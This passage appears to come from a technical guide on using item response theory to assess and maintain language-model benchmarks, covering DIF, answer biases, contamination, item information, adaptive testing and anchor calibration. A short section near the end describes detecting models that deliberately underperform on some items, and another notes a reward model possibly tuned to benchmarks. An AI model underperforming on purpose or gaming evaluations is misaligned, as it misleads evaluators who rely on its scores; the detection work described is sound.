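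A rough calculation suggests that serious errors explain only a minority of the DIF, at least in German. Correcting the German questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 93.6% to 100%, a gain of 16 questions. The cross-language study found DIF in at least 34% of its 187 tested MGSM items in every language, or about 64 items. Errors serious enough to make a strong model fail could therefore account for at most a quarter of those in German. Milder errors may have affected only the small models in that study. Other errors had little effect. Most models solved a German problem that had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday". Repeating the DIF analysis on the corrected MGSM, which later work such as *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) uses, would show how much of the effect remains.

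The shape of the curve can also help show whether translation errors caused a gap between languages. A mistranslation that changes the problem should lower the curve's ceiling, because even models that find the task easy will give the wrong answer. In *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic tasks in several languages, scores were instead close to 100% in all languages on the simplest problems. Gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity, as they would if the language made the task itself harder. The researchers also translated prompts from the worst-performing languages back into English, tested two Gemini models on them, and concluded that translation errors did not cause the gaps.

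### Habits in choosing an answer

The answer format matters most on items a model cannot solve. Suppose a family of models answers "Yes" to 90% of the yes/no items it cannot solve. Its probability of a correct response has a floor of 0.9 on items whose correct answer is "Yes" and 0.1 on items whose correct answer is "No", so its curves for the "Yes" items are almost flat. If another family has the opposite bias, both can get the same score on a balanced test even though every item shows differential item functioning (DIF).

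*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, also from November 2026, found models that come close to this extreme. It extends the Rasch model with a map:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the overall level of model $m$, $\beta_i$ is the easiness of item $i$, and $z_m$ and $w_i$ are their positions on a two-dimensional map. The closer a model is to an item, the better its chance of solving it. Items end up close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on them. The researchers fitted this equation to the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH items.

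Items with the same correct answer often clustered together. In Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles, the model BgGPT was right on all 122 items with the answer "Yes" and on none of the 128 with the answer "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their accuracies were 48.8% and 51.2%, so judging by total score alone, both would appear to be guessing. A third model solved most items of both kinds.

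The researchers measured the pattern by taking each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counting how many shared its correct answer. They rescaled the result so that 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The rescaled score was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items, 0.70 for valid-or-invalid items and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

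Clustering alone does not prove that models have answer habits, because "Yes" items may require different reasoning from "No" items. A separate experiment tested the effect of scoring directly, with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks. The researchers gave the models the same prompt with lettered options and scored either the probability of each letter or the probability of each option's full text. Scoring by letter raised the agreement measure by 0.09 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13), or by 0.06 without the smallest model. Only the scoring changed, so it must have caused the increase. Showing the letters while still scoring the text did not strengthen the pattern.

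When the researchers assigned new letters to the options, the models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. A bias towards particular letters is therefore not the main explanation. But the options stayed in the same order, so some models may have favoured a position, such as the first option. Shuffling the order would test this.

The study also estimates how much each model gains or loses from its answer habits. Removing that estimate from the BBH scores moved models by a median of 61 places. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 right answers ended up 717 places apart. These moves depend partly on the convention that each model's effects average zero over 41 different correct answers, all weighted equally. Seventeen of those answers are numbers from a counting task with 250 items, so 4% of the items determine 41% of the average. With separate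 effects for each task, the median move was 22 places.

Correcting for letter effects is also a poor substitute for a better format. In the experiment, the ranking from letter scoring correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from text scoring without letters, excluding the smallest model. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.88.

Answer habits can also affect questions without lettered options. An example is the bAbI deduction task, Task 15. One item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. In the factor analysis of these items in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 "wolf" items fell into another. A third contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items. (The published counts add up to 1,021, although the text gives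 1,000 items.)

The deduction is the same in all these items, so the clusters suggest that some models favour certain animals. A model might choose "wolf" because people commonly fear wolves. An evaluator could test this by swapping the animals' names throughout each item, which leaves the deduction unchanged. If the clusters then match the new answers, the names cause the clusters.

Changing the format can create new faults. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options to MMLU questions, which lowers the curve's floor by making a lucky guess less likely. But Balepur and colleagues, using their toolkit, found more than one correct option in 22% of MMLU-Pro items, compared with 10% in MMLU. In one question about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and an added option is "does not change". Equivalent options like these also lower the curve's ceiling, because a model that knows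 the answer can still be marked wrong.

### What contamination does to a curve

Contamination can raise an item's floor, lower its difficulty or flatten its slope, depending on which models have seen the item. If a share $s(\theta)$ of the models at ability $\theta$ have memorised the answer, and the others follow the item's true curve $P(\theta)$, then the observed curve is

$$P^*(\theta) = P(\theta) + s(\theta)\,\big(1 - P(\theta)\big)$$

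The table applies this to an item with a true slope of 2 and a true difficulty of 1.

| Who has memorised the answer | $\theta = -1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 40% of models at every ability | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 80% of models at abilities of 1 and above | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 80% of models at abilities of 0 and below | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

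If 40% of models at every ability have memorised the answer, the floor of the item's characteristic curve rises to 0.4. A two-parameter fit fixes the floor at zero, so it would make the item look easy and rather uninformative, with a difficulty of about −0.2 and a slope of about 0.9.

Memorisation among strong models makes the item look more discriminating than it is. Between abilities of 0 and 1, the curve rises as steeply as one with a slope of 4.2 and a difficulty of about 0.5. This pattern could easily arise if the newest models are both the most able and the most likely to have seen the item. Memorisation among weak models makes the curve dip in the middle, as a faulty item's curve might. If only one family has memorised the answer, the item shows DIF in that family's favour.

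### Items that appear online

Balepur and colleagues looked for contamination by searching the web for each question together with its answer. GPT-5 then judged whether the item appeared in the results, and it agreed with human annotators 71% of the time. It was right for 86% of the items it reported as online, but it missed many others that were online too. An item's presence online also does not prove that any model trained on it.

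The ten models scored higher on the items found online than on the others in only four of the 12 datasets. The gap was 10 percentage points on MMLU (85% against 75%), 3 on ARC, 9 on HellaSwag and 20 on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. The HellaSwag figure means little, because the search found at most about five of the 1,000 sampled items online.

In the other eight datasets, the models scored about 1 to 5 points lower on the items found online, and most of these differences were within the margins of error. These datasets were AQuA, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, QASC, SAT, SuperGPQA and TruthfulQA, which cover subjects from mathematics to everyday knowledge. A lack of exposed items cannot explain the TruthfulQA result, because the toolkit found 47% of that dataset's items online. The paper's general statement that contaminated items tend to inflate accuracy therefore depends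 on a minority of the datasets.

Even the clear difference on MMLU may have a cause other than contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a test for contamination, points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and so are more likely to recur online. Balepur and colleagues report that the online items had lower average difficulty and discrimination, which fits both this explanation and contamination.

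Removing the online items did not change the rank of any of the ten models. Developers can all collect the same public pages, so widespread contamination may make an item easier for every model without favouring any of them. A change in ranking is more likely when one developer has used a source that the others have not.

### A model that agreed with wrong keys

Agreement with a wrong answer key is better evidence of contamination than a high score, because subject knowledge should lead a model to a different answer. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers.

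The anomaly appeared on benchmarks that ask which answer people would prefer, but not on factual multiple-choice questions. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference datasets, and some test items may have been among them. Or they may have tuned the model too closely to these benchmarks without training on the test items, for example by generating training data with similar features or by repeatedly choosing the version with the best benchmark score. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart using the answers alone.

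New items could help distinguish a model that has learned one of the mechanical rules behind the wrong labels, such as preferring the short answer, from one that has only memorised the old items. An evaluator could apply the rule to new prompts, including some where it gives the wrong label. Only the model that had learned the rule would still agree with the wrong labels.

Reward models can also have a legitimate advantage on preference benchmarks. As a group, they did better on these than their overall ability predicted, and worse on factual benchmarks. The typical difference was 0.2 to 0.5 units of ability. Developers train reward models to compare answers, so this pattern is expected even without leaked items. Most showed no unusual agreement with the wrong labels.

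### Do high floors reveal contamination?

Zhou and colleagues propose that unusually high floors are a warning sign of contamination. A constant share of memorising models would raise the floor, as in the table above. But Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the items with high floors had appeared in any model's training data, and guessing and easy items can explain much of the pattern.

ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU had the highest average floors of the 11 benchmarks. All three use multiple-choice questions, so models can guess the answers. They were also the three easiest benchmarks. Across all 11, floor and easiness had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

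With only 12 models, four of them weak, a high floor on a single item is weak evidence. If the four weak models knew nothing and guessed independently on four-option questions, at least three of them would be right 5% of the time, or on about 1,200 of the 24,084 items in MMLU and HellaSwag. If all 12 models solve an item, a floor near 1 and a very low difficulty fit the answers equally well.

Other evidence doesn't support the proposal either. HellaSwag had the second-highest average floor, but Balepur and colleagues found almost none of its items online. GSM8K had a lower average floor than GPQA Diamond, although Peter and colleagues note that researchers have long suspected GSM8K of being contaminated. Guessing is nearly useless on GSM8K's open-ended questions, so the answer format seems to affect the floor more than any contamination does. A high floor can still be a reason to investigate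 an item, particularly if the question is open-ended and hard for other models of similar ability.

### Separating memory from skill

Suppose one developer trains a model on law textbooks and another trains a model on the law questions in MMLU. If both models solve the same questions, their rows in the response matrix will be identical, so an evaluator needs evidence from outside the matrix to tell which model learned the subject.

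The most direct check for memorised answers is to write parallel items, which are new questions that require the same skills, and give both sets to the suspect model and to comparison models. Suppose the suspect model scores 80% on 200 old items and 60% on 200 new ones, while the comparison models score 60% and 58%. The new items seem to be about 2 points harder, which leaves 18 points of the suspect model's 20-point drop unexplained. The standard error of the 20-point drop is about 4.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A model that had learned law from textbooks should do about as well on the new items. Rewording the old items takes less work, but it can miss a model that can still produce a memorised answer when the wording changes.

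Evaluators can also use release dates, because a model cannot have memorised an item created after its training ended. They can compare each model's results on items from before and after its training cut-off, but the two sets must be equally hard. To get an uncontaminated measure of difficulty, *Excess Separability* recommends reference models that are older than the benchmark or have verified clean training data. However, many older models are too weak to show how hard the most difficult items are.

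*Excess Separability* uses a model's internal activations to estimate how likely the model is to have seen each item in training. It then compares the model's accuracy on the quarter of items it is most likely to have seen and the quarter it is least likely to have seen, after resampling them to match in difficulty. The comparison has to use items that were not used to fit the estimate, because otherwise a gap would appear even without contamination. Estimates for single items are noisy, so the method tests for contamination only in the benchmark as a whole.

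When developers publish their training data, an evaluator can search it for the items. An exact search will miss reworded copies, and finding an item does not show that the model remembered it. To avoid both problems, the evaluator can train two copies of a small model on the same data, add a random half of the benchmark to one copy's training, and compare the two copies on both halves. Because the half is random, skill in a subject cannot explain a larger gap between the copies on the added items. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show how memorisation changes real curves, and whether high floors identify the items that the models had seen.

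## Choosing which tasks a benchmark should keep

A task's value depends on what the benchmark is for, so maintainers should decide on the purpose before they look at any item's statistics. Ranking the strongest models requires items that those models sometimes fail. Following one model through its training requires items of every difficulty, because the model solves almost nothing at first and may solve most of them by the end. Catching regressions, which are skills that a new version of a model has lost, requires items that the old version solved reliably. Certifying that a model is above or below a threshold requires items whose difficulty is close to that threshold.

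### From information to a standard error

For every use except catching regressions, an item's Fisher information is a good guide to its value. The formula follows from the log-likelihood of a single answer $y$, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the two-parameter model, its derivative with respect to ability is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\big[y \log P + (1 - y)\log(1 - P)\big] = a\,(y - P)$$

At the model's true ability, this derivative averages 0, and the average of its square is the Fisher information. A right-or-wrong answer has a variance of $P(1 - P)$, so the information is $I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P)$.

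If a model's answers are independent given its ability, the information from different items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is then roughly

$$\text{SE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}$$

The three invented items from earlier are A (slope 2, difficulty 0), B (slope 0.5, difficulty 0) and C (slope 2, difficulty 2). At an ability of 2, their information is 0.07, 0.05 and 1.00, respectively. The table gives the standard errors for tests of 100 such items.

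| Test | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items like A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 100 items like B | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 100 items like C | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50 like A and 50 like C | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

C is by far the best item for ranking models near an ability of 2, where 25 items like C are as precise as 354 like A. Near 0, A is best. The mixed test is never the most precise, but it works about equally well over the whole range, so it suits a training run. For an evaluator to be 95% confident that a model is above a threshold of 2, the model's estimate must exceed 2 by about 0.16 on the C test, or by 0.62 on the A test.

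A steeper item gives more information at its peak, but over a narrower range of capability. Information stays above half its peak within $1.76/a$ units of the difficulty, which is 0.88 units for A and 3.5 for B. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, describing a steep one as sensitive only within a narrow range of capability.

Guessing lowers the information, especially for weak models. With a floor $c$ and a ceiling $d$, the formula becomes

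$$I(\theta) = \frac{a^2\,(P - c)^2\,(d - P)^2}{(d - c)^2\,P\,(1 - P)}$$

If item A had four options and a floor of 0.25, its information would fall from 1 to 0.6 at an ability of 0, and from 0.42 to 0.11 at an ability of −1. A test for weak models therefore gains a lot from open-ended questions.

### Choosing a fixed short test

Language processing researchers first used item curves mainly to study the items themselves, and later to shorten benchmarks. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) grouped similar items, picked about 100 representative ones per benchmark, and used them to estimate full scores to within about two percentage points on average. A later method, metabench, cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 items, according to a post on *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

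The simplest way to choose items by information is to add up each item's information over all the models and keep the items with the highest totals. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares this with a step-by-step rule that adds whichever item most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. The two rules can choose very different tests. Suppose three models have an ability of 0 and one has an ability of 2, and the test has room for 100 items like A or C. The simple rule picks 100 items like A, because three of the four models are at A's difficulty. This gives standard errors of 0.10 at ability 0 and 0.38 at ability 2. The step-by-step rule picks about 70 items like A and 30 like C, which gives standard errors of 0.12 and 0.17.

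Zhou and colleagues tested whether items selected for their information rank models as people would. They built a reference ranking from Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, two public sites where people vote on models' answers. They then ranked the models by their scores on different selections of items from the 11 benchmarks and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely each ranking agreed with the reference.

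| Items used | Tau with weak models included | Tau for strong models only | Variance of strong models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000 with the steepest slopes | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.0000 |
| 400 with the most information | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.0030 |

The steepest items only separated weak models from strong ones. The strong models had practically identical scores on them, so a benchmark for frontier models should not select items by slope alone.

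The rise from 0.24 to 0.90 is impressive but depends on very few models. The tau values for strong models fit multiples of 1/21, which implies seven models, or 21 pairs. The full set ordered eight pairs differently from the human ranking, and the 1,000 most informative items ordered only one differently. A random order of seven models would agree this well only 7 times in 5,040, so luck is unlikely to explain this agreement. But Zhou and colleagues estimated the item parameters from the same models they ranked, and nobody knows whether the 1,000 items would rank seven other models equally well.

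The selection may also have made the ranking of weak models worse. With weak models included, the values are consistent with ten models, which form 45 pairs. The number of reversed pairs then fell only from eight to seven. If both comparisons used the same 1,000 items, six of those seven reversals involved a weak model, compared with none on the full set.

Mandujano Reyes reanalysed 70% of the same data and found that the most informative items were worse than random items at recovering the full ranking of all 12 models. With 1,000 items scored by accuracy, tau was 0.69 for the most informative items and 0.89 for random ones. Averaging each item's information over the uncertainty in its difficulty raised tau for the selected items to 0.87, still no better than random. Mandujano Reyes argues that the full ranking comes from the same fitted model and is easy to recover. That explains why random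 items did well, but not why the selected ones did worse. A more likely reason is that items chosen for one level of ability give little information about models at other levels. At the ability of the best model, 88% of the items had almost no information.

According to the reanalysis, only two of the 66 pairs of models differ clearly in ability. This must overstate the uncertainty, because the models range in ability from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3 and each answered more than 29,000 items, which gives its accuracy a standard error of at most 0.3 percentage points.

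Keeping only the items with the highest slopes also works poorly when the aim is to predict scores on the full benchmark. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) grouped items by their parameters and kept the most typical item from each group. When they instead kept the items with the highest slopes, the prediction error rose substantially, because those items covered only a small part of the range of difficulties and slopes.

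### Adapting the test to the model

An adaptive test picks each item based on the model's earlier answers. Suppose a test has five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a slope of 2, and the prior on ability is standard normal. The test starts with the item at 0, which is the most informative for an average model. If the model solves it, the ability estimate (the most probable value) rises from 0 to 0.52, and the item at 1 is now the most informative one left. The estimate then rises to about 1.10 if the model solves that item, or drops to about 0.30 if it fails. The test ends when it reaches a fixed length or a target standard error.

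In a long adaptive test, every model tends to solve about half of the items it gets, so models have to be compared by their ability estimates rather than their accuracy. The developer also has to wait for each answer before the next item can be chosen, whereas a fixed test can be run all at once.

Hofmann and colleagues used an adaptive test to follow six models through pretraining. They fitted two-parameter curves to results from 102 other models, leaving out close relatives of the six. They tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each model on six benchmarks. To measure validity, they used results on one benchmark to predict each version's rank on a related one, for example from ARC Challenge to MMLU, and counted how many places the prediction was off. To measure noise, they added up the ups and downs of the training curve and divided the total by the curve's overall change. Lower values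 are better on both measures.

| Measure | Items | Accuracy on random items | Ability from random items | Ability from adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 items, most of the gain in validity came from replacing accuracy with estimated ability, and most of the reduction in noise came from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, choosing them adaptively no longer affected validity much but still halved the noise. The smoother training curves also predicted other results at least as well as the noisier ones did. Smoothness alone would not prove that the measurement was better, because a model can really get worse for a while during training.

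The adaptive test also detected progress that accuracy did not show. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items did not rise consistently, but its estimated ability kept increasing. For another model, the test needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway to reach a standard error equal to the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

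In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to more than 3,000 finished models. They fitted three-parameter curves to 90% of the models and tested the rest. Each test gave at least 30 items and stopped when it reached a target standard error or 500 items. The tests needed between 30 and 89 items per benchmark. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from 41 items differed by 0.157 on average from estimates based on 5,600 items. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is about a third of one percent of a list of 3,000.

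The test picked each item at random from the five most informative, rather than always giving the top one. This stops it from relying on a few items, some of which probably look informative only by luck.

### Predicting tasks the model has not attempted

A short test is more useful if it also predicts performance on other benchmarks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the curves to 55 models and tested the predictions on the other ten. They described each model by one general ability and three more specific ones. When they predicted a new model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted, the average error was below 7 percentage points after 16 adaptively chosen items and below 6 points after 128.

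Predictions that are off by 6 or 7 points show roughly what a model can do, but they are far too inaccurate to rank close competitors. The method also needs other models' answers to the 112 tasks, so it cannot predict results on a completely new benchmark. Its advantage disappeared when many items were used, and in fixed tests of 1,024 items, a separate regression for each task made better predictions.

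Items also differ greatly in cost. With GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reading task cost 60 times as much as a question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's information by the number of tokens it was likely to use, which cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Among the invented items, one like C is as informative as 14 like A at an ability of 2. But if C costs 60 times as much as A, the same money buys 60 items like A, which together provide about four times as much information as C. Choosing only the cheapest items did not work, because many were uninformative.

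### When random items are good enough

Random selection often does as well as more careful selection once a test has more than a few dozen items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared fixed, adaptive and random tests on eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 models. The researchers split the models 20 times, each time using three quarters of them to choose the items and then predicting the full scores of the rest. Ten adaptive items predicted scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items on HarmBench and two other benchmarks of similar or larger size. With 25 items, the error was 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

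The same study found that the eight benchmarks measured three fairly distinct abilities: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. The researchers built a fixed 25-item test for each ability, using less than 2% of the suite in total. Compared with random tests of the same size, these tests reduced the error from 0.062 to 0.047 for refusal, but only from 0.067 to 0.065 for contextual harm. Mixing the abilities in one test worked badly. The truthfulness test had a rank correlation of 0.73 with full TruthfulQA scores, but a test with the same number of items spread over all the benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.60.

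Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested several selection methods on 70 benchmarks. With a tenth of the items from 44 text benchmarks, random selection estimated full scores with an average error of 3.17 percentage points, compared with 3.26 for *tinyBenchmarks*. The weakness of random selection is that it occasionally draws a very unrepresentative subset. Because the same items tend to be easy for different models, a subset that is too easy raises nearly every model's score, and testing more models does not average this error out.

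Their remedy is to draw many random subsets and keep the one on which a few test models score closest to their average on a larger sample. This lowered the error on the text benchmarks from 3.17 to 2.67 points. The improvement matters most to evaluators who want to estimate a model's score on the full benchmark. It matters less to those who only compare models on the same items, because a subset that is three points too easy for every model leaves their ranking unchanged.

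Choosing items by information can also make a test look more precise than it is, because the steepest items lose part of their slope when researchers refit them on other models. For items near the model's ability, the standard error is inversely proportional to the slope. If the steepest items keep 68% to 76% of their slope, as they did in the safety study with priors, the test's true standard error is 1.3 to 1.5 times the calculated one. Without priors, it would be 2.6 to 3.6 times the calculated one.

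The results are fairly consistent. With 10 to 30 items, choosing them carefully helps a lot, and adapting the selection to each model helps more. With several hundred, a random sample balanced by subject and difficulty is usually enough to estimate scores. Separating the strongest models still requires choosing items for that purpose, because most items in an old benchmark, and so in a random sample of it, are too easy for those models.

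### From a curve to a decision

An item's curve rarely settles its fate alone, because the same shape can have several causes. The table lists what to check before acting.

| What the answers show | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steep curve, difficulty within the range that matters | The key, and signs of contamination | Keep |
| Steep curve, but all current models are far above it | Whether a failure would reveal a regression | Move to a regression set, or retire |
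| No model solves it | Whether an expert can solve it and the grader accepts the answer | Keep for future models, outside the fit |
| Falling curve | The strong models' answers | Repair and rescore, or retire if nobody can repair it |
| Curve that levels off at a low ceiling | A second correct answer, a strict grader, or results from stronger models | Repair a fault; keep if it was only too hard |
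| Flat curve | Guessing, a faulty question or a separate skill | Repair a fault; keep a skill the benchmark needs; otherwise retire |
| Jump between weak and strong models, flat within each group | The curve for the strong models alone | Keep for broad screening, drop from frontier rankings |
| Different curves for different model families | Whether the benchmark should measure the skill behind the difference | Keep if it should, but do not use as an anchor |
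| Same slope and difficulty across refits, families and release dates | Whether the item has stayed private | Hold as an anchor |

Retiring an item means leaving it out of the score, not deleting it. The old answers can still help link future fits, and an item too easy for today's best models may suit a small model trained next year.

Anchor items need stricter standards than ordinary items because a fault in one distorts the scale for all the others. They should also cover every subject and the full range of difficulty. The items with the steepest characteristic curves make a poor set of anchors because they don't provide this coverage.

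### Items worth keeping despite their statistics

Most selection statistics favour items that agree with the rest of the benchmark. If 80 items test mathematics and 20 test law, the law items will tend to have lower item-rest correlations and flatter slopes. An analyst who removes the worst items and refits will find that the remaining ones agree better, and may mistake this for an improvement even though the benchmark no longer tests law. Before fitting, Li and colleagues dropped items that over 95% of models solved or that correlated with the total at less than 0.1. This filter removes many broken items, but it can also remove sound items that test a rare skill.

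Setting a quota for each subject prevents this and reduces precision only slightly. Suppose the mathematics items have a slope of 2, the law items have a slope of 1, and every item's difficulty equals the model's ability. A test of 100 mathematics items estimates that ability with a standard error of 0.100. With 80 mathematics and 20 law items, the standard error is 0.108. This calculation assumes that one ability covers both subjects. If knowledge of law is a separate ability, the law items need a separate score, and their information about mathematics is irrelevant.

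Regression tests need items that provide almost no information about overall ability, so selecting items by information would remove them. Suppose an old version of a model solves each of 20 easy date calculations 98% of the time. If nothing has changed, the new version has a 0.7% chance of failing three or more. If its chance of success on each has dropped to 70%, that chance rises to 96%.

Easy items also help to show whether a model is answering normally. In the safety study, researchers tested this by instructing models to be extremely cautious, either on every item or only on some. They used a statistic that measures how improbable a pattern of answers is. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 80% to 100% of the runs in which models were cautious on only some items. It missed most of the runs in which they were cautious on every item, because the answers looked like those of a normal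 model with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability estimate from a 40-item test with its earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs.

A short adaptive test can't support the first of these checks. It picks items that the model has about a 50% chance of solving, and if the chance is exactly 50% on each of ten items, all 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers are equally probable, so none is surprising. Evaluators who worry about selective underperformance should add some items that the model ought to pass easily.

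Differential item functioning (DIF) is better used to pick which items to read and which to avoid as anchors than to decide alone which items to keep or cut. An item that every model solves shows no DIF but is useless for ranking. An item with high DIF may measure a skill that one family of models really has. Zheng and Yang also found that keeping only the low-DIF half of a benchmark can reverse the order of many nearly tied models.

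### Adding new items without breaking the scale

A benchmark that only retires items soon becomes too easy, so maintainers have to add new ones. If they refit everything together each time, all the old abilities and difficulties change a little, and published results stop being comparable. Habba and colleagues avoid this with fixed parameter calibration, a standard method in human testing:

1. Fit the curves for the first set of items to the answers of a group of reference models.
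2. Choose a small set of anchors and fix their parameters permanently.
3. Give a new set of items to the reference models and estimate only the new parameters, holding the old anchors fixed.
4. Choose anchors from the new items and fix those as well.
5. Test each new model on the anchors alone, estimate its ability and predict its full scores.

In the simplest case, the third step is a logistic regression on known abilities, which leaves the old items' parameters unchanged. If models with ability 1 solve a new item 27% of the time and models with ability 2 solve it 50% of the time, the item's difficulty is 2 and its slope is 1.

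Habba and colleagues tested the method with 395 models on six benchmarks and with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, adding one benchmark or subject at a time in random order. With 100 anchors from each, the predicted scores were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not grow as they added more benchmarks or subjects. On the six benchmarks, the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the true rankings, compared with 0.91 for random items. On MMLU, anchors and random items both reached 0.98, as expected given that 100 items are about 40% of the average subject and all of abstract algebra.

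The six benchmarks needed about 100 reference models for reliable results, and 25 were too few. Some reference models must also be able to solve the new items, so maintainers should add strong models before they add hard items. They should also check that new models have answered enough of the same items as old ones. *Messier* warns that models' abilities are comparable only when the models have taken enough of the same benchmarks.

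Fixing the anchors' difficulties permanently assumes that they never change. If an anchor leaks into training data, it will become easier for new models, and holding its difficulty fixed will make this look like a rise in ability. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) fits each period separately, filters out unsuitable anchors, and links the results through the rest, giving more weight to anchors with more answers. The method repeats the link for every draw from the fitted distribution, so each item's uncertainty includes the uncertainty of the link. Fitting periods separately takes more work, but it gives maintainers a chance to notice that an anchor's difficulty has changed.

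Sometimes a new model is beyond the range of all existing items. In that case, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) generates new items near the model's limit and places them on the same scale as a fixed set of anchors for each task category.

Predicting difficulty from an item's text can reduce the testing needed. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trained a model to do this, using 22 benchmarks and 183 language models, and also trained a generator that writes questions of a requested difficulty. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) predicts whether models will solve questions that were not used in fitting, and treats this as harder when the questions come from an unfamiliar kind of task.

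Such a prediction is best used as a starting value. For an item like A, answers from 30 models of known ability give a difficulty with a standard error of 0.23 units. If the prediction has a standard error of 0.8, it would get only about 8% of the weight when the two estimates are combined. The prediction is most useful for deciding which of many candidate items to test first. It can't reveal a wrong answer key or a faulty grader, so an item shouldn't count toward the score based on a text prediction alone.

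### When to refit

Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the fit regularly, because every item that no model in the original pool solved gets the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model quickly moves to those items, but their difficulty estimates don't distinguish the moderately hard ones from the nearly impossible ones.

Specific triggers are more useful than a fixed calendar for deciding when to refit the item response model. Maintainers should refit when the standard error at the best model's ability is larger than the gaps they want to measure, when the anchor items' difficulties no longer agree with each other, or when repairing a faulty key or grader has affected enough items to change the ability estimates. Each refit needs a version number and a link to the previous scale. Rerunning a few old models under the current settings will show whether a change in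 prompts or grading has caused a shift.

### Checking the cut on models outside the fit

A shorter test nearly always agrees with the full one on the models whose results were used to choose its items, so it should be checked on models that were not used to fit the curves or choose the items. A random split makes this check too easy if the pool contains families of near-copies, so all models from the same family or developer should be on one side of the split. *tinyBenchmarks* also tried a split by date, with older models for choosing the items and newer ones for testing. This is harder because the newer models are stronger, but it matches how people will use the benchmark.

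The comparison also has to allow for the items that the short and full tests share. Even if all models had the same ability, scores on a random half of the items would correlate at about 0.71 with the full scores, only because the full scores include that half. Krumdick and colleagues avoid this by setting aside 128 items per task that no selection method could use, which is possible for any benchmark with enough items.

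The maintainers should then compare the new test's error with the errors of at least 100 random tests of the same length and subject mix to see whether selecting the items was worthwhile. They should report results separately for weak and strong models, since an average can hide a failure in either group. If the chosen items produce lower error than the random ones on old models but not on new ones, the selection has overfitted to the old models, and the maintainers should use a balanced random sample until they have enough answers from newer models to choose again.
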